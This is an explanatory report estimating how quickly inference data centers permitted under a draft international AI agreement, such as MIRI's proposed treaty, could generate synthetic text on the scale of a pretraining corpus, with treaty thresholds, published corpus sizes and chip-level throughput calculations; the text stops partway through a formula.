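# How fast inference facilities could generate synthetic text on the scale of a pretraining corpus

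## What is being estimated and why an agreement on AI would need it

Synthetic text is text that a language model generates and that someone keeps to train another model. Any data center that runs language models can produce it. How fast a site could do so can be estimated from its number of chips, the speed at which each chip generates text, and a few downward adjustments. The estimate matters most for proposed international agreements on AI that would ban or cap the training of new models but let chips in monitored buildings keep running existing ones.

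### From one model's output to another model's training data

A language model processes text in units called tokens. A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one, and in English it averages about four to five bytes. A trillion tokens therefore take up about four to five terabytes, which fit on one large hard drive. The model consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a procedure that combines them with the text so far to give a probability for every possible next token.

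Training sets those numbers. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer runs a large body of text through the model, usually trillions of tokens. This text is the pretraining corpus. The model predicts each next token, and software compares the prediction with the actual token and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. Later stages, together called post-training, adapt the model to conversation or problem solving and also change the weights.

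Inference runs a finished model without changing its weights, as happens each time a chatbot replies. An operator gives the model a prompt, the model computes the probabilities for the next token, software picks a token and appends it, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete.

A model's reply differs from a training document only in what people do with it afterwards. To make a corpus, an operator chooses an existing model as the generator and sends it millions of prompts. A prompt might ask it to rewrite a web page as a textbook passage or to solve a mathematical problem step by step. Software discards faulty outputs and near copies and stores the rest. When a developer later pretrains a new model on the stored text, the new model learns to predict the generator's sentences just as it would learn to predict a person's. The generator's weights never change during this process. The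 two models can run in different buildings, years apart and under different owners.

Developers have a reason to generate synthetic text on this scale. *Transparency as Architecture* (2026), a paper on the EU's labeling rules, describes a shortage of data as a significant impediment to the next generation of AI systems and lists pretraining large models among the uses of synthetic data.

### A draft agreement that bans large training runs and permits inference

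The main example below is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit which argues that building superhuman AI with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. Its Technical Governance Team published the full text with commentary in November 2025, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition which other states would join. An Executive Council, at first just those two governments, would make the decisions, and a Coalition Technical Body would count chips and inspect sites. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

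The draft's limits on training are in FLOP, short for floating-point operations, which are additions or multiplications of numbers that can have a fractional part. A count of FLOP is an amount of arithmetic, much as a kilowatt-hour is an amount of energy. It is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, the rate at which a chip does arithmetic, because the two have nearly the same abbreviation. The total for a training run grows with the number of parameters in the model and the number of tokens that pass through it. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but the draft limits arithmetic because an inspector can count it in advance, while nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

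Article IV bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP may go ahead under monitoring if the developer reports the code, all the training data and the expected FLOP beforehand, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site both approve in writing. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no permission. A further limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to post-training, mainly to stop large modifications of models that were already in circulation when the treaty took effect. According to the commentary, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, three times the limit for a training run.

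Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* and found that four would make training illegal above a specific amount of compute. MIRI's limit is the lowest of the four. One of the others sets the limit at 10^25 FLOP, and two set it at 10^27 FLOP.

Enforcing a cap on training requires knowing what the world's chips are doing, so the draft also covers hardware. It measures chips in H100-equivalents, after an Nvidia chip that performs 990 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. Under Article V, anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents in one cluster (about $500,000 worth in 2025) must keep them in a facility declared to the Coalition Technical Body. Owners keep their chips, and large data centers can stay where they are. The threshold follows from the training limits. The drafters calculate that 16 H100s running at 8-bit precision and half their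 peak speed would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP but two years to reach 10^24.

Article VII provides for continuous verification inside the declared facilities, by means such as resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power and network traffic. It also lets the Technical Body restrict how the chips operate. The operator must switch off any chips that inspectors cannot confirm are free of prohibited work, but may run the rest. Scher and colleagues give existing versions of ChatGPT as an example of a legitimate use, and list continued access to such services as one incentive for states to join. A permitted inference facility is a declared site that may run existing models but may not do large-scale training.

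### The stockpile question

Can a facility that never trains anything still stockpile the raw material for a stronger model?

Article II of the draft defines a training run as a computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters. Chips that are generating a corpus optimize no parameters, so on a plain reading their FLOP count toward neither threshold, however many they perform. The same article lists "data generation" among the methods used to create frontier models, along with architectures, optimizers and data curation. But it excludes methods that do not change a trained model's parameters, such as prompting. Writing a corpus is data generation done by prompting, so it arguably fits both the list and the exclusion. Article VIII, which restricts research into better ways of training general-purpose models, might cover someone who invents a new method of generating synthetic text. It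 is much less clear that it would cover someone who runs an existing method on a hundred thousand chips.

European law counts differently. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, and *Recital 111*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, includes synthetic data generation in that total. The Commission's 2025 guidelines do the same, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research center, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommend counting all computation that contributes directly to a deployed model's parameter updates. They name synthetic data from other models as one of the techniques that blur the old boundary between phases of a model's life. Borrowing the European rule would close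 only part of the gap in MIRI's draft, however, because the rule adds the computation used to generate text to the total for the model trained on it. If nobody has yet trained a model on a store of text, an inspector has no total to add that computation to.

In a post explaining its choice of training limits, the MIRI team notes that the empirical scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its training compute, assume fixed algorithms and fixed data quality. The team therefore calls adopting the 10^24 limit a "gamble" that 10^24 FLOP is too little to train a superintelligence with the algorithms of the day and "pre-agreement data quality". A limit on FLOP bounds how much text a developer can train a model of a given size on, but not how good that text is. If the best models from before the agreement spent the following years writing and filtering text, the data available for a run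 of 10^24 FLOP could become better than the drafters had in mind.

A declared run offers the least opportunity to exploit this, since inspectors would have access to the training data and could refuse approval. The greater concern is an undeclared run, or a run by a state that has left the agreement. Under the draft, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a state must give twelve months' notice before withdrawing, and during that time the other parties may act to make sure that it does not retain the capacity to pursue superintelligence. That is practicable for chips, but harder for a corpus of ten trillion tokens, which fits on a few drives and is easy to copy. Scher and colleagues also worry about breakout time, the interval between a group's decision to build a superintelligence and its success. A finished corpus would leave the group with one less task to complete in that interval.

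There are good reasons not to overstate this. A great deal of human text and large synthetic corpora already exist, and the draft would not delete either, so a new stockpile helps a violator only to the extent that it is better than what the violator already has. *Transparency as Architecture* also treats how far synthetic text can replace real data as an open question. Scher and colleagues judged that, as of August 2025, inference on existing models did not obviously seem able to bring superintelligence substantially nearer. But they warned that monitoring inference becomes harder the longer capabilities advance before an agreement begins.

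In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) would ideally have rules that directly prohibit dangerous AI development and deployment, but they consider that intractable for now. They settle for verifying a proxy, that chips are not doing large training runs. Even this is hard to show, because most chips that run AI can also train it, as MIRI's *Summary* of the paper notes. The usual signs of training are heavy traffic between chips and characteristic patterns of power draw. A fleet generating a corpus need not show either sign, because it is doing inference. From outside the building, it may look much like a fleet serving customers.

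So the stockpile is possible in principle, and the proposed instruments are not designed to find it. Whether negotiators need to address it depends largely on how fast a typical permitted facility could generate a useful corpus. They can ignore the matter if it would take a century, but probably not if it would take a month.

### The formula

The time a facility needs is the size of the corpus divided by the number of usable tokens the facility adds to it each day:

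days = D / (N × r × u × s × y × 86,400)

| Symbol | Meaning | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| D | Target: the tokens the finished corpus must contain, after filtering | tokens |
| N | Accelerators at the facility, each being one AI chip package with its memory | a count |
| r | Throughput: output tokens per second per accelerator, as a benchmark gives it | tokens per second |
| u | Utilization: the output the fleet sustains over weeks, divided by what r would give | fraction |
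| s | Share: the part of the working capacity that goes to writing the corpus | fraction |
| y | Yield: the part of the generated tokens that survives filtering and deduplication | fraction |
| 86,400 | Seconds in a day | seconds per day |

In the denominator, N × r is the speed of the whole fleet if every chip matched its benchmark result. Multiplying by u lowers this to the fleet's speed over weeks of real operation, including idle periods and breakdowns. The share s removes capacity that serves other users, y removes text that the makers of the corpus discard, and the last number converts seconds to days. Errors in these terms multiply too, so someone who sets r, u and y each at double its true value will get one eighth of the correct time.

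Under an agreement like MIRI's, N, the number of chips, would be the best known input. Each state must file a register of its covered clusters that lists the type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers of the chips, and update it at least every 90 days. The formula needs the actual number of chips rather than a total in H100-equivalents. That total measures only arithmetic speed, and a chip's speed at generating text also depends on other things.

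Anyone who has the chip and the model can measure throughput, r, in an afternoon. But on a given chip r varies by orders of magnitude with the size of the generator, the length of the prompts and the number of requests the chip handles at once, so a figure for r means little unless it comes with the generator and the conditions it applies to.

Operators can read u from their logs, but outsiders mostly have to guess it. Here u is a fraction of benchmark throughput, which is already below the chip's peak arithmetic rate. In the drafters' calculation for 16 H100s, "50 percent utilization" means a fraction of that peak rate, so using it as u would discount the same loss twice.

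An operator chooses the share s and can change it overnight. An analyst who wants the fastest possible case sets s to 1. Yield is the least well known quantity, because the makers' filtering can range from strict to almost none. Yield also doesn't measure whether the tokens they keep would teach a new model anything. The target D is partly a choice as well. Developers have published the sizes of many corpora, in trillions of tokens, but the right one for comparison depends on the model that someone would want to train.

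## Setting the target: how many tokens make a pretraining corpus

Published sizes of pretraining corpora give a plausible range for D, the target number of tokens in the formula. Meta trained Llama 3.1, a leading open model released in 2024, on 15 trillion tokens. Some open models of 2026 were trained on about twice as many. These counts need careful interpretation because developers use similar words for different quantities and only part of the text is synthetic.

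### Published training totals

The largest totals in the table below come from *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on two models by the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Two team leads at Poolside, which builds coding models, reported a total close to these for Laguna S in a conference talk, *The Messy Reality of Scale* (Abdin and McHardy, 2026). The figures for NVIDIA's Nemotron family come from *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), and those for Trinity Large, by the American company Arcee AI, come from the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar et al., 2026). Two South Korean models, described in *Motif 3* (2026) and the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), were trained on fewer tokens.

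| Model | Developer | Tokens seen in pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 33 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek | 32 trillion |
| Laguna S | Poolside | 30 trillion |
| Nemotron 3 Super | NVIDIA | 25 trillion |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | NVIDIA | 25 trillion |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | NVIDIA | 20 trillion |
| Trinity Large | Arcee AI | 17 trillion |
| Llama 3.1 (2024) | Meta | 15 trillion |
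| Motif 3 | Motif Technologies | 12.5 trillion |
| A.X K2 | SK Telecom | 8.2 trillion (sum of its stages) |

Larger models are not always trained on more text. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Ultra, the largest of its three models, on the fewest tokens. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their flagship models closed, and may have trained them on more tokens than were used for any model in the table.

The amount of text in a token also varies somewhat between developers, because each can use its own tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens. Sirovatka and colleagues ran five tokenizers over the same English web text and got between 4.64 and 4.84 bytes per token, a spread of about 4 percent. In French the spread was 19 percent. Motif's tokenizer can merge several words into one token, and *Motif 3* estimates that its 12.5 trillion tokens would come to more than 15 trillion with any of the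 tokenizers it used for comparison. Bytes per token also depend on the kind of text. Step-by-step reasoning averages about 3.6, so a trillion tokens of it hold roughly a quarter less text than a trillion tokens of ordinary English. These differences can be ignored in an estimate that is already uncertain by a factor of two or more for other reasons.

### Three counts that are easy to confuse

A developer's pool is all the text it has stored and could train on. For each model, the developer selects a mix from the pool. The number of unique tokens in the mix counts each selected passage once, while the number of tokens seen in training counts a passage each time the model reads it. The table above gives tokens seen, which also determines how much arithmetic a run takes.

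A model can be trained on many more tokens than its corpus contains, because text can be repeated. NVIDIA's model card for Nemotron 3 Ultra lists 131 training datasets totaling 14.8 trillion tokens, but the model was trained on 20 trillion. If training drew on all of the datasets, each passage appeared about 1.35 times on average. Repetition was uneven, because NVIDIA gave some high-quality material more weight in the last quarter of the run.

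A model can also be trained on fewer tokens than its data mix contains. Arcee trained Trinity Large on 17 trillion tokens from a mix of 20 trillion. SK Telecom planned a first stage of about 8 trillion tokens for A.X K2 but used only the first 6.4 trillion.

The pool and the mix can differ even more. Abdin and McHardy reported that Poolside's synthetic corpus had reached 6 trillion tokens and was still growing, and that synthetic text made up 13 percent of the pretraining mix for an earlier model, Laguna XS.2. The 6 trillion is a pool, and Poolside generated part of it after settling the mix for XS.2. If XS.2 had been trained on all 6 trillion, its mix would have totaled about 46 trillion tokens, more than any model in the table was trained on.

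Developers do not always make clear whether a token count is the size of the datasets or the number of tokens processed in training. In its card for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, which it previewed in August 2026, NVIDIA (2026) lists a "Training Data Size" of more than 20 trillion tokens, which could be either.

D should count unique tokens, because a facility has to generate a passage only once, however many times a model trains on it. Counting all tokens seen in training would overstate the work, by about a third for a corpus like Nemotron 3 Ultra's.

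Repetition has limits, though. Poolside at first favored quality over quantity, but as its training runs grew, they repeated the same high-quality passages too often. According to Abdin and McHardy, this made the models stop improving earlier than the team wanted. Poolside then replaced some of the repeats with rewritten versions of the same documents. Much of the demand for synthetic pretraining text comes from similar shortages of high-quality text.

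### How much of a recent corpus is synthetic

Arcee AI's Trinity Large is one of the best publicly documented cases of a model trained on trillions of synthetic tokens. DatologyAI prepared all the pretraining data, a mix of 20 trillion tokens in three phases of 13, 4 and 3 trillion, with more mathematics and code in the later phases. Arcee trained the model on 17 trillion of those tokens, drawn from the phases in the same proportions.

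For this work, DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens. About 6.5 trillion of them were rephrasings of web pages. The company selected high-quality pages and had language models rewrite them, for example as question-answer pairs, in a more instructive tone, or in a denser form. Similar methods produced about 1 trillion tokens in other languages, and rewriting code files produced another 0.8 trillion. The job ran on clusters with several types of GPU and used vLLM, a common open-source program for serving language models. An ordinary inference facility would therefore have most of what it needs to do the same.

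Sirovatka and colleagues give the number of synthetic tokens generated but not their share of the 17 trillion tokens the model was trained on. If all 8.3 trillion went into the 20-trillion-token mix once, they made up about 41 percent of it, and the model was trained on about 7 trillion of them. The true figures would be lower if DatologyAI discarded some of the output, and higher if the mix repeated some of it.

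An earlier corpus, Nemotron-CC, is an English dataset of 6.3 trillion tokens that NVIDIA built from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. About 2 trillion of those tokens are synthetic. *Building Nemotron-CC, A High-Quality Trillion Token Dataset for LLM Pretraining* explains that NVIDIA wanted synthetic text because the strict quality filters behind some earlier datasets removed up to 90 percent of the text, which left too little for a training run of 15 trillion tokens. NVIDIA had a model rewrite the lower-quality pages in the style of Wikipedia and turn the higher-quality ones into questions and answers, condensed passages and lists of facts.

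Later Nemotron corpora contain more synthetic text, but its exact share is hard to work out. The largest category in Nemotron 3 Ultra's mix combines filtered web pages with synthetic rewrites of web pages. It supplied about 49 percent of the first 15 trillion tokens and 38 percent of the last 5 trillion, or about 9 trillion in all. The rewritten web text can't exceed that total, but other categories also contain synthetic material. *DeepSeek-V4* gives no synthetic share, but it reports that DeepSeek filtered batches of automatically generated text out of its web data to reduce the risk of model collapse, the deterioration that can follow when models train on other models' output.

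Synthetic datasets have grown fast. In 2024 the synthetic dataset Cosmopedia contained 25 billion tokens, and DatologyAI's output for Trinity was more than 300 times as large. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, has generated over a trillion tokens to find out which ways of rephrasing work best. It writes that the latest models train on trillions of synthetic tokens, "matching the volume of unaltered data". The use of trillions of synthetic tokens is well documented, but the synthetic shares above run from 13 percent to perhaps 41 percent, below the half that matching would require.

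A corpus is also easy for other developers to reuse. In *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), NVIDIA promised to release over 10 trillion tokens of its datasets. About 70 percent of Motif 3's corpus, or nearly 9 trillion tokens, is Nemotron data, both synthetic and human-written. NVIDIA also reuses its own data. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, it added 212 billion new tokens to an existing 10 trillion.

### What a training run under the cap could use

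To compare these corpora with the limit of 10^24 FLOP in MIRI's draft agreement, one needs the arithmetic cost of training. A standard approximation is

training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens seen

The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP that training takes per token for each parameter in use. Processing the token takes about 2 FLOP, one multiplication and one addition, and calculating how to adjust the parameter takes about 4 more. The rule leaves out the work of comparing each token with earlier ones, so its totals are slightly too low, especially for training on long documents.

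Active parameters are the ones a model uses for a given token. Most large models now use a mixture-of-experts design, which splits the parameters into many groups and sends each token through only a few of them. Trinity Large has 400 billion parameters, but only 13 billion are active, so its training took about 6 × 13 billion × 17 trillion, or 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using the total parameter count instead would make this estimate about thirty times too high.

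| Model | Active parameters | Training FLOP by the rule | Tokens the same model could see within 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 3.4 trillion |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 55 billion | 6.6 × 10^24 | 3.0 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 12.8 trillion |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 12 billion | 1.8 × 10^24 | 13.9 trillion |
| Laguna S | 8 billion | 1.4 × 10^24 | 20.8 trillion |
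| Trinity Large | 13 billion | 1.3 × 10^24 | 12.8 trillion |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 3 billion | 4.5 × 10^23 | 56 trillion |

Only Nemotron 3 Nano fits under the cap as its developer trained it. Several other models exceed the cap by less than a factor of two, so modestly smaller versions of them could fit.

The cap limits the product of model size and tokens, so a developer can use more text by training a smaller model. A model with 5.1 billion active parameters could be trained on about 33 trillion tokens within 10^24 FLOP, as many as DeepSeek-V4-Pro was. A legal run could therefore use a corpus as large as any in the first table, but the model would have about a tenth of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's active parameters.

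### Does a stockpile matter if large training runs are banned?

A critic could argue that if the agreement stops large training runs, even a large stock of synthetic text is harmless, because text does nothing until someone trains a model on it. Rules about synthetic text would then burden inference facilities without improving safety. The token counts lend this some support. A model with Trinity Large's active parameters could be trained on 12.8 trillion tokens under the cap, and the datasets that NVIDIA has promised to publish would cover most of that, so a developer who stays within the cap is not short of text.

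Such a developer might still lack better text, which the cap does not restrict. NVIDIA trained a model with Llama 3.1's 8-billion-parameter design on 15 trillion tokens, 7.2 trillion of them from Nemotron-CC. It scored 70.3 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, while Meta's original, trained on the same number of tokens, scored 65.3 percent. By the rule above, each run took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, so both would have been under the cap. The comparison cannot show how much of the gain came from the synthetic text, because Nemotron-CC's human text was also selected differently and the remaining tokens may have differed too.

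Experiments for Nemotron 3 Ultra better isolate the effect of the added data. NVIDIA took a partly trained Nemotron 3 Nano and trained it on another 100 billion tokens that included new legal datasets, most of them written or reworked by a model. Its average on LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tasks, rose from 64.6 to 74.7. The extra training took roughly 2 × 10^21 FLOP, far below the draft's limit of 10^23 for post-training. In a second experiment of the same length on a different model, adding synthetic questions and answers raised the score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, from 30.8 to 41.9.

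These gains are large for so little computation, but they are narrow. NVIDIA made the questions and answers from the training portions of public benchmarks, so some of the improvement may come from familiarity with the style of the tests. In the same experiment, the mathematics average rose only from 87.6 to 87.9, and the score on a harder version of MMLU rose by less than two points. DeepSeek-V4-Flash offers broader evidence, since it beats DeepSeek's older V3.2 on most benchmarks with about a third of the active parameters. However, *DeepSeek-V4* credits improvements in architecture, training methods and data, and does not separate their effects.

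Hugging Face cites the largest claim, from Kang and colleagues (2025), who trained over 1,000 models and found that a mix with about 30 percent rephrased text could reach a given level of performance 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone. If that held for runs near the cap, 10^24 FLOP would achieve what takes 5 to 10 × 10^24 FLOP with web text alone, and the cap would be much looser than its drafters intended. Whether synthetic text works this well at scale is a separate dispute. On the evidence here, better data clearly makes models below the cap more capable, but nothing suggests that it could bring them close to superintelligence.

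A stockpile also matters because it could shorten breakout time. A group that abandons the agreement would train above the cap, so it would need more text than a lawful developer, and Poolside's trouble with repetition suggests that good, distinct text becomes scarce as training runs grow. The group would not need to have produced the text itself. Motif trained mostly on NVIDIA's data, and Arcee on data that another company had prepared.

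How much time the stockpile would save depends on how much compute it took to write. Generating a token requires only the forward pass used in training, about 2 FLOP per active parameter. A generator with 3 billion active parameters would need about 5 × 10^22 FLOP to write 8 trillion tokens, less than 4 percent of what Trinity Large took to train. A group with enough chips for the training run could write that text after breakout and lose little time. A generator with 49 billion active parameters would need about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, about 60 percent of Trinity's training compute. Both figures exclude the compute needed to process prompts. Generation would also take longer than the FLOP counts suggest, because chips usually do less arithmetic per second when generating text than when training.

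Abdin and McHardy describe much the same divide in practice. Simple rephrasing can use small models because the substance comes from the source document, while more elaborate material needs longer procedures that take more compute. A stockpile of rephrased web pages would therefore help only a little in a breakout. Trillions of tokens of original reasoning or teaching material from a very large model would help more, especially if the group had few chips of its own. Such a group could use text that permitted facilities had spent years generating with far more hardware than it could hide.

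### Why one trillion and twenty trillion tokens

One trillion tokens is a reasonable size for a substantial part of a pretraining corpus. It is ten times the length of the NVIDIA experiments that produced measurable gains, and it matches the multilingual portion of DatologyAI's output. It is also close to the most that a mid-sized model could be trained on under the draft's post-training limit, since 10^23 FLOP is enough to train a model with 13 billion active parameters on about 1.3 trillion tokens. A facility that needed decades to generate this much text would pose no practical concern.

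The target is 20 trillion tokens, the size of a whole pretraining corpus. Nemotron 3 Ultra was trained on that many tokens, and the mix for Trinity Large is the same size. A model with about 8 billion active parameters could train on all of it once within the cap of 10^24 FLOP. This is a deliberately demanding target for synthetic text. It is more than twice what DatologyAI generated, and none of the developers above reports training a model on synthetic text alone. At the synthetic share in the 41 percent case for Trinity, a corpus of this size would need about 8 trillion synthetic tokens.

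The number of days is proportional to D, so the result for one target can be scaled to any other. Nemotron-CC's synthetic portion would take twice as long as one trillion tokens, and a corpus of 33 trillion would take 1.65 times as long as one of 20 trillion. However, D counts only tokens that survive filtering, and the 8 trillion for Trinity is the number generated. Using 8 trillion as D with a yield below 1 would therefore overestimate the size of the job DatologyAI did.

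## Calculating the ceiling on tokens per second from a chip's specifications

To generate each output token, a chip must do some arithmetic and read some data from its memory. Dividing the chip's top speed at each task by the amount of that work each token requires gives two ceilings on throughput (r in the formula), and actual throughput cannot exceed the lower one. Engineers call this a roofline calculation. The version below draws on *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) and *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*.

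### Three numbers from the datasheet

The calculation uses the chip's peak arithmetic rate, its memory capacity and its memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second that can move from memory to the arithmetic units. The table gives all three for the H100 and for the chips in three newer NVIDIA racks, each linking 72 chips.

| Chip | Memory | Bandwidth | Peak FLOP per second, 8-bit | Peak FLOP per second, 4-bit |
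|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 SXM | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 1.98 × 10^15 | none listed |
| GB200 rack | 186 GB | 8 TB/s | 5 × 10^15 | 10 × 10^15 |
| GB300 rack | 278 GB | 8 TB/s | 5 × 10^15 | 15 × 10^15 |
| Vera Rubin rack | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s | 17.5 × 10^15 | 35 × 10^15 |

The most common mistake in this calculation is to use an arithmetic rate that is double the usable one. NVIDIA lists the H100 at 3,958 trillion FLOP per second at 8-bit precision and 1,979 trillion at 16-bit. Both figures assume sparsity, a feature that lets the chip skip work when half of a model's weights are zeros in a fixed pattern. Most models don't have that pattern, so the usable "dense" rates are half as high. Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 Specs* gives the dense 16-bit rate as 989 trillion.

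NVIDIA's datasheet for a whole GB300 rack also gives the rate with sparsity, 720 × 10^15 FLOP per second at 8 bits. The cloud provider Verda lists the dense rate as 360 × 10^15, or 5 × 10^15 per chip. The figure for usable memory per GB300 chip comes from SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*. Announced specifications can also change before a product ships. In January 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* reported 22 TB/s of bandwidth per Rubin chip, but NVIDIA now lists 19.2 TB/s, about 13 percent less.

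### The arithmetic ceiling

Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter, so

r ≤ C / (2 × A)

where C is the chip's peak dense FLOP per second at the precision in use and A is the number of active parameters. Meta's Llama 3 70B is a dense model, meaning that it uses all of its 70 billion parameters for every token. On an H100 at 8-bit precision, its ceiling is 1.98 × 10^15 / (2 × 70 × 10^9), or about 14,100 tokens per second.

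The rule leaves out attention, the part of the model that compares the new token with earlier ones. Erdil estimates that attention takes 4 × layers × attention heads × head size × context length FLOP per token, where context length is the number of tokens the new one is compared with. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers and 64 heads of size 128. With 2,000 tokens of context, attention adds about 5 billion FLOP to the 140 billion for the weights, which lowers the ceiling to about 13,600 tokens per second.

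### The memory ceiling

A chip generates a text one token at a time, and for each token it has to read the weights from memory again because its arithmetic units can hold only a small part of them at once. Llama 3 70B takes up 70 GB at 8 bits per weight, which an H100 needs 21 milliseconds to read. With a single text in progress, the chip can therefore generate at most 48 tokens per second, about 0.3 percent of the arithmetic ceiling.

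Operators avoid most of this waste by batching, which means generating many sequences of text at the same time. The chip applies each weight it reads to every sequence in the batch, so a batch of 100 sequences yields 100 tokens for one reading of the weights.

Sequences cannot share everything, though. Attention needs two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token in a sequence. The chip stores them in a KV cache so that it does not have to recompute them at every step. Each sequence has its own cache, and the chip must read all of it to generate that sequence's next token. The number of bytes a cache needs per token of context is

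k = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number

Llama 3 70B has 64 attention heads but only 8 key-value heads, because each group of eight attention heads shares one. At one byte per number, k is 2 × 80 × 8 × 128, or about 164 kilobytes. A sequence with 2,000 tokens of context needs about 330 megabytes.

Large models usually run on a group of chips that splits one copy of the weights. If nothing slows the chips except reading memory, one step takes

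step time = (W + b × L × k) / (n × M)

Each step adds one token to every sequence, so the group's throughput is the batch size divided by the step time. Dividing by the number of chips gives the throughput of one:

r ≤ b × M / (W + b × L × k)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| W | Size of the weights the group reads in a step, in bytes |
| b | Batch size: sequences the group works on at once |
| L | Average context per sequence, in tokens, including what the model has written so far |
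| k | KV cache per token of context, in bytes |
| n | Chips in the group |
| M | Memory bandwidth of one chip, in bytes per second |

The weights and caches also have to fit in the group's memory, which limits b.

Suppose a facility uses Llama 3 70B to rewrite web pages, with prompts of 1,500 tokens and outputs of 1,000. Halfway through an output the context is 2,000 tokens, so L is 2,000. On a standard server with eight H100s, the memory ceiling rises with batch size as follows:

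| Batch size | Step time | Tokens per second for each sequence | Memory ceiling per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 ms | 381 | 48 |
| 16 | 2.8 ms | 356 | 712 |
| 64 | 3.4 ms | 295 | 2,360 |
| 256 | 5.7 ms | 174 | 5,570 |
| 1,024 | 15.1 ms | 66 | 8,460 |
| 1,739 (memory full) | 23.9 ms | 42 | 9,100 |

Increasing the batch from 1 sequence to 16 raises throughput almost 15-fold, because the time to read the weights barely changes. Increasing it from 256 to 1,024 raises throughput by only about half, because by then the chips spend most of each step reading caches. Throughput cannot exceed M / (L × k), or about 10,200 tokens per second here, at any batch size. Llama 3 70B therefore never reaches its arithmetic ceiling on this job. At 8-bit precision on an H100, it stays below that ceiling whenever the average context exceeds about 1,500 tokens.

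The textbook uses an older model, Llama 2 13B, on eight of Google's TPU v5e chips to show how much the cache matters. In theory, raising the batch size from 16 to 240 increases the chips' combined throughput only from 788 to 964 tokens per second. With a cache one-fifth the size, a batch of 240 would reach 4,529. Neither batch of 240 would fit in the eight chips' memory, so the comparison accounts for the time spent reading the cache but not for whether the chips could store it.

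Erdil assumes that a chip can do arithmetic while it reads memory, so only the slower task determines the total time. The textbook *How To Scale Your Model* instead adds the time for reading caches to the time for the other calculations, which would lower the last row of the table from 9,100 tokens per second to about 5,900. Erdil's assumption gives the safer upper bound, because better software can increase the overlap.

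### Why a corpus job can use larger batches than a chat service

The batch size in the last row of the table would suit few chat services, because each user would receive 42 tokens per second when the same server could deliver almost 300 with a smaller batch. In Erdil's model, a provider whose customers value speed highly would run Llama 3 70B on seven H100s with a batch of 136, giving each user 107 tokens per second. Each chip would then generate about 2,100 tokens per second, less than a quarter of the memory ceiling.

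The makers of a synthetic corpus can accept slower sequences in return for more total output, because nobody is waiting for individual pages. They can also fill batches from a queue of millions of prompts, while a chat service can only batch requests that arrive at about the same time. According to the textbook, batches of 240 are hard to achieve in practice except in bulk work.

Sources disagree somewhat about how much an operator gains by accepting slower output. *Write-up of Reiner Pope's Lecture* (Solmaz, 2026) summarizes a talk in which Pope, the head of the chip startup MatX, argued that a "slow mode" for a commercial model would not be much cheaper than ordinary service. A busy provider already shares each read of the weights across a large batch, and batching cannot share the reads of the caches. But Pope also noted that providers charge three to five times as much for output tokens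 as for input tokens, and inferred that memory reads make output several times more expensive than its arithmetic alone would. MatX has similarly put efficiency at about 10 percent in inference, against 70 percent in training. An operator that accepts slower output can recover the efficiency lost to small batches, but can recover the efficiency lost to cache reads only by using shorter contexts or a model with a smaller cache.

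### A mixture-of-experts model on the same chip

DeepSeek-V3 has roughly 700 billion parameters, of which about 37 billion are active for each token. Its arithmetic ceiling on an H100 at 8 bits is therefore 1.98 × 10^15 / (2 × 37 × 10^9), or about 26,700 tokens per second.

The memory ceiling depends on how many of the model's parameter groups, or experts, a whole batch uses. A single sequence needs only a few. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* calculates the single-user ceiling for GLM-5, another mixture-of-experts model, which requires reading about 21 GB of weights per token at 4-bit precision. Eight B200 chips with a combined bandwidth of 64 TB/s could therefore generate at most 3,047 tokens per second for one user. Different sequences use different experts, so a large batch uses nearly all of them. By Erdil's formula, if each token activates one expert in 32 at random, a batch of 100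 sequences uses about 96 percent of the experts. For large batches, W is therefore the size of the entire model, about 700 GB for DeepSeek-V3.

It takes a larger batch to make reading that many weights worthwhile. For a dense model with short contexts, Erdil shows that the two ceilings meet at a batch of

b* = p × C / (2 × M)

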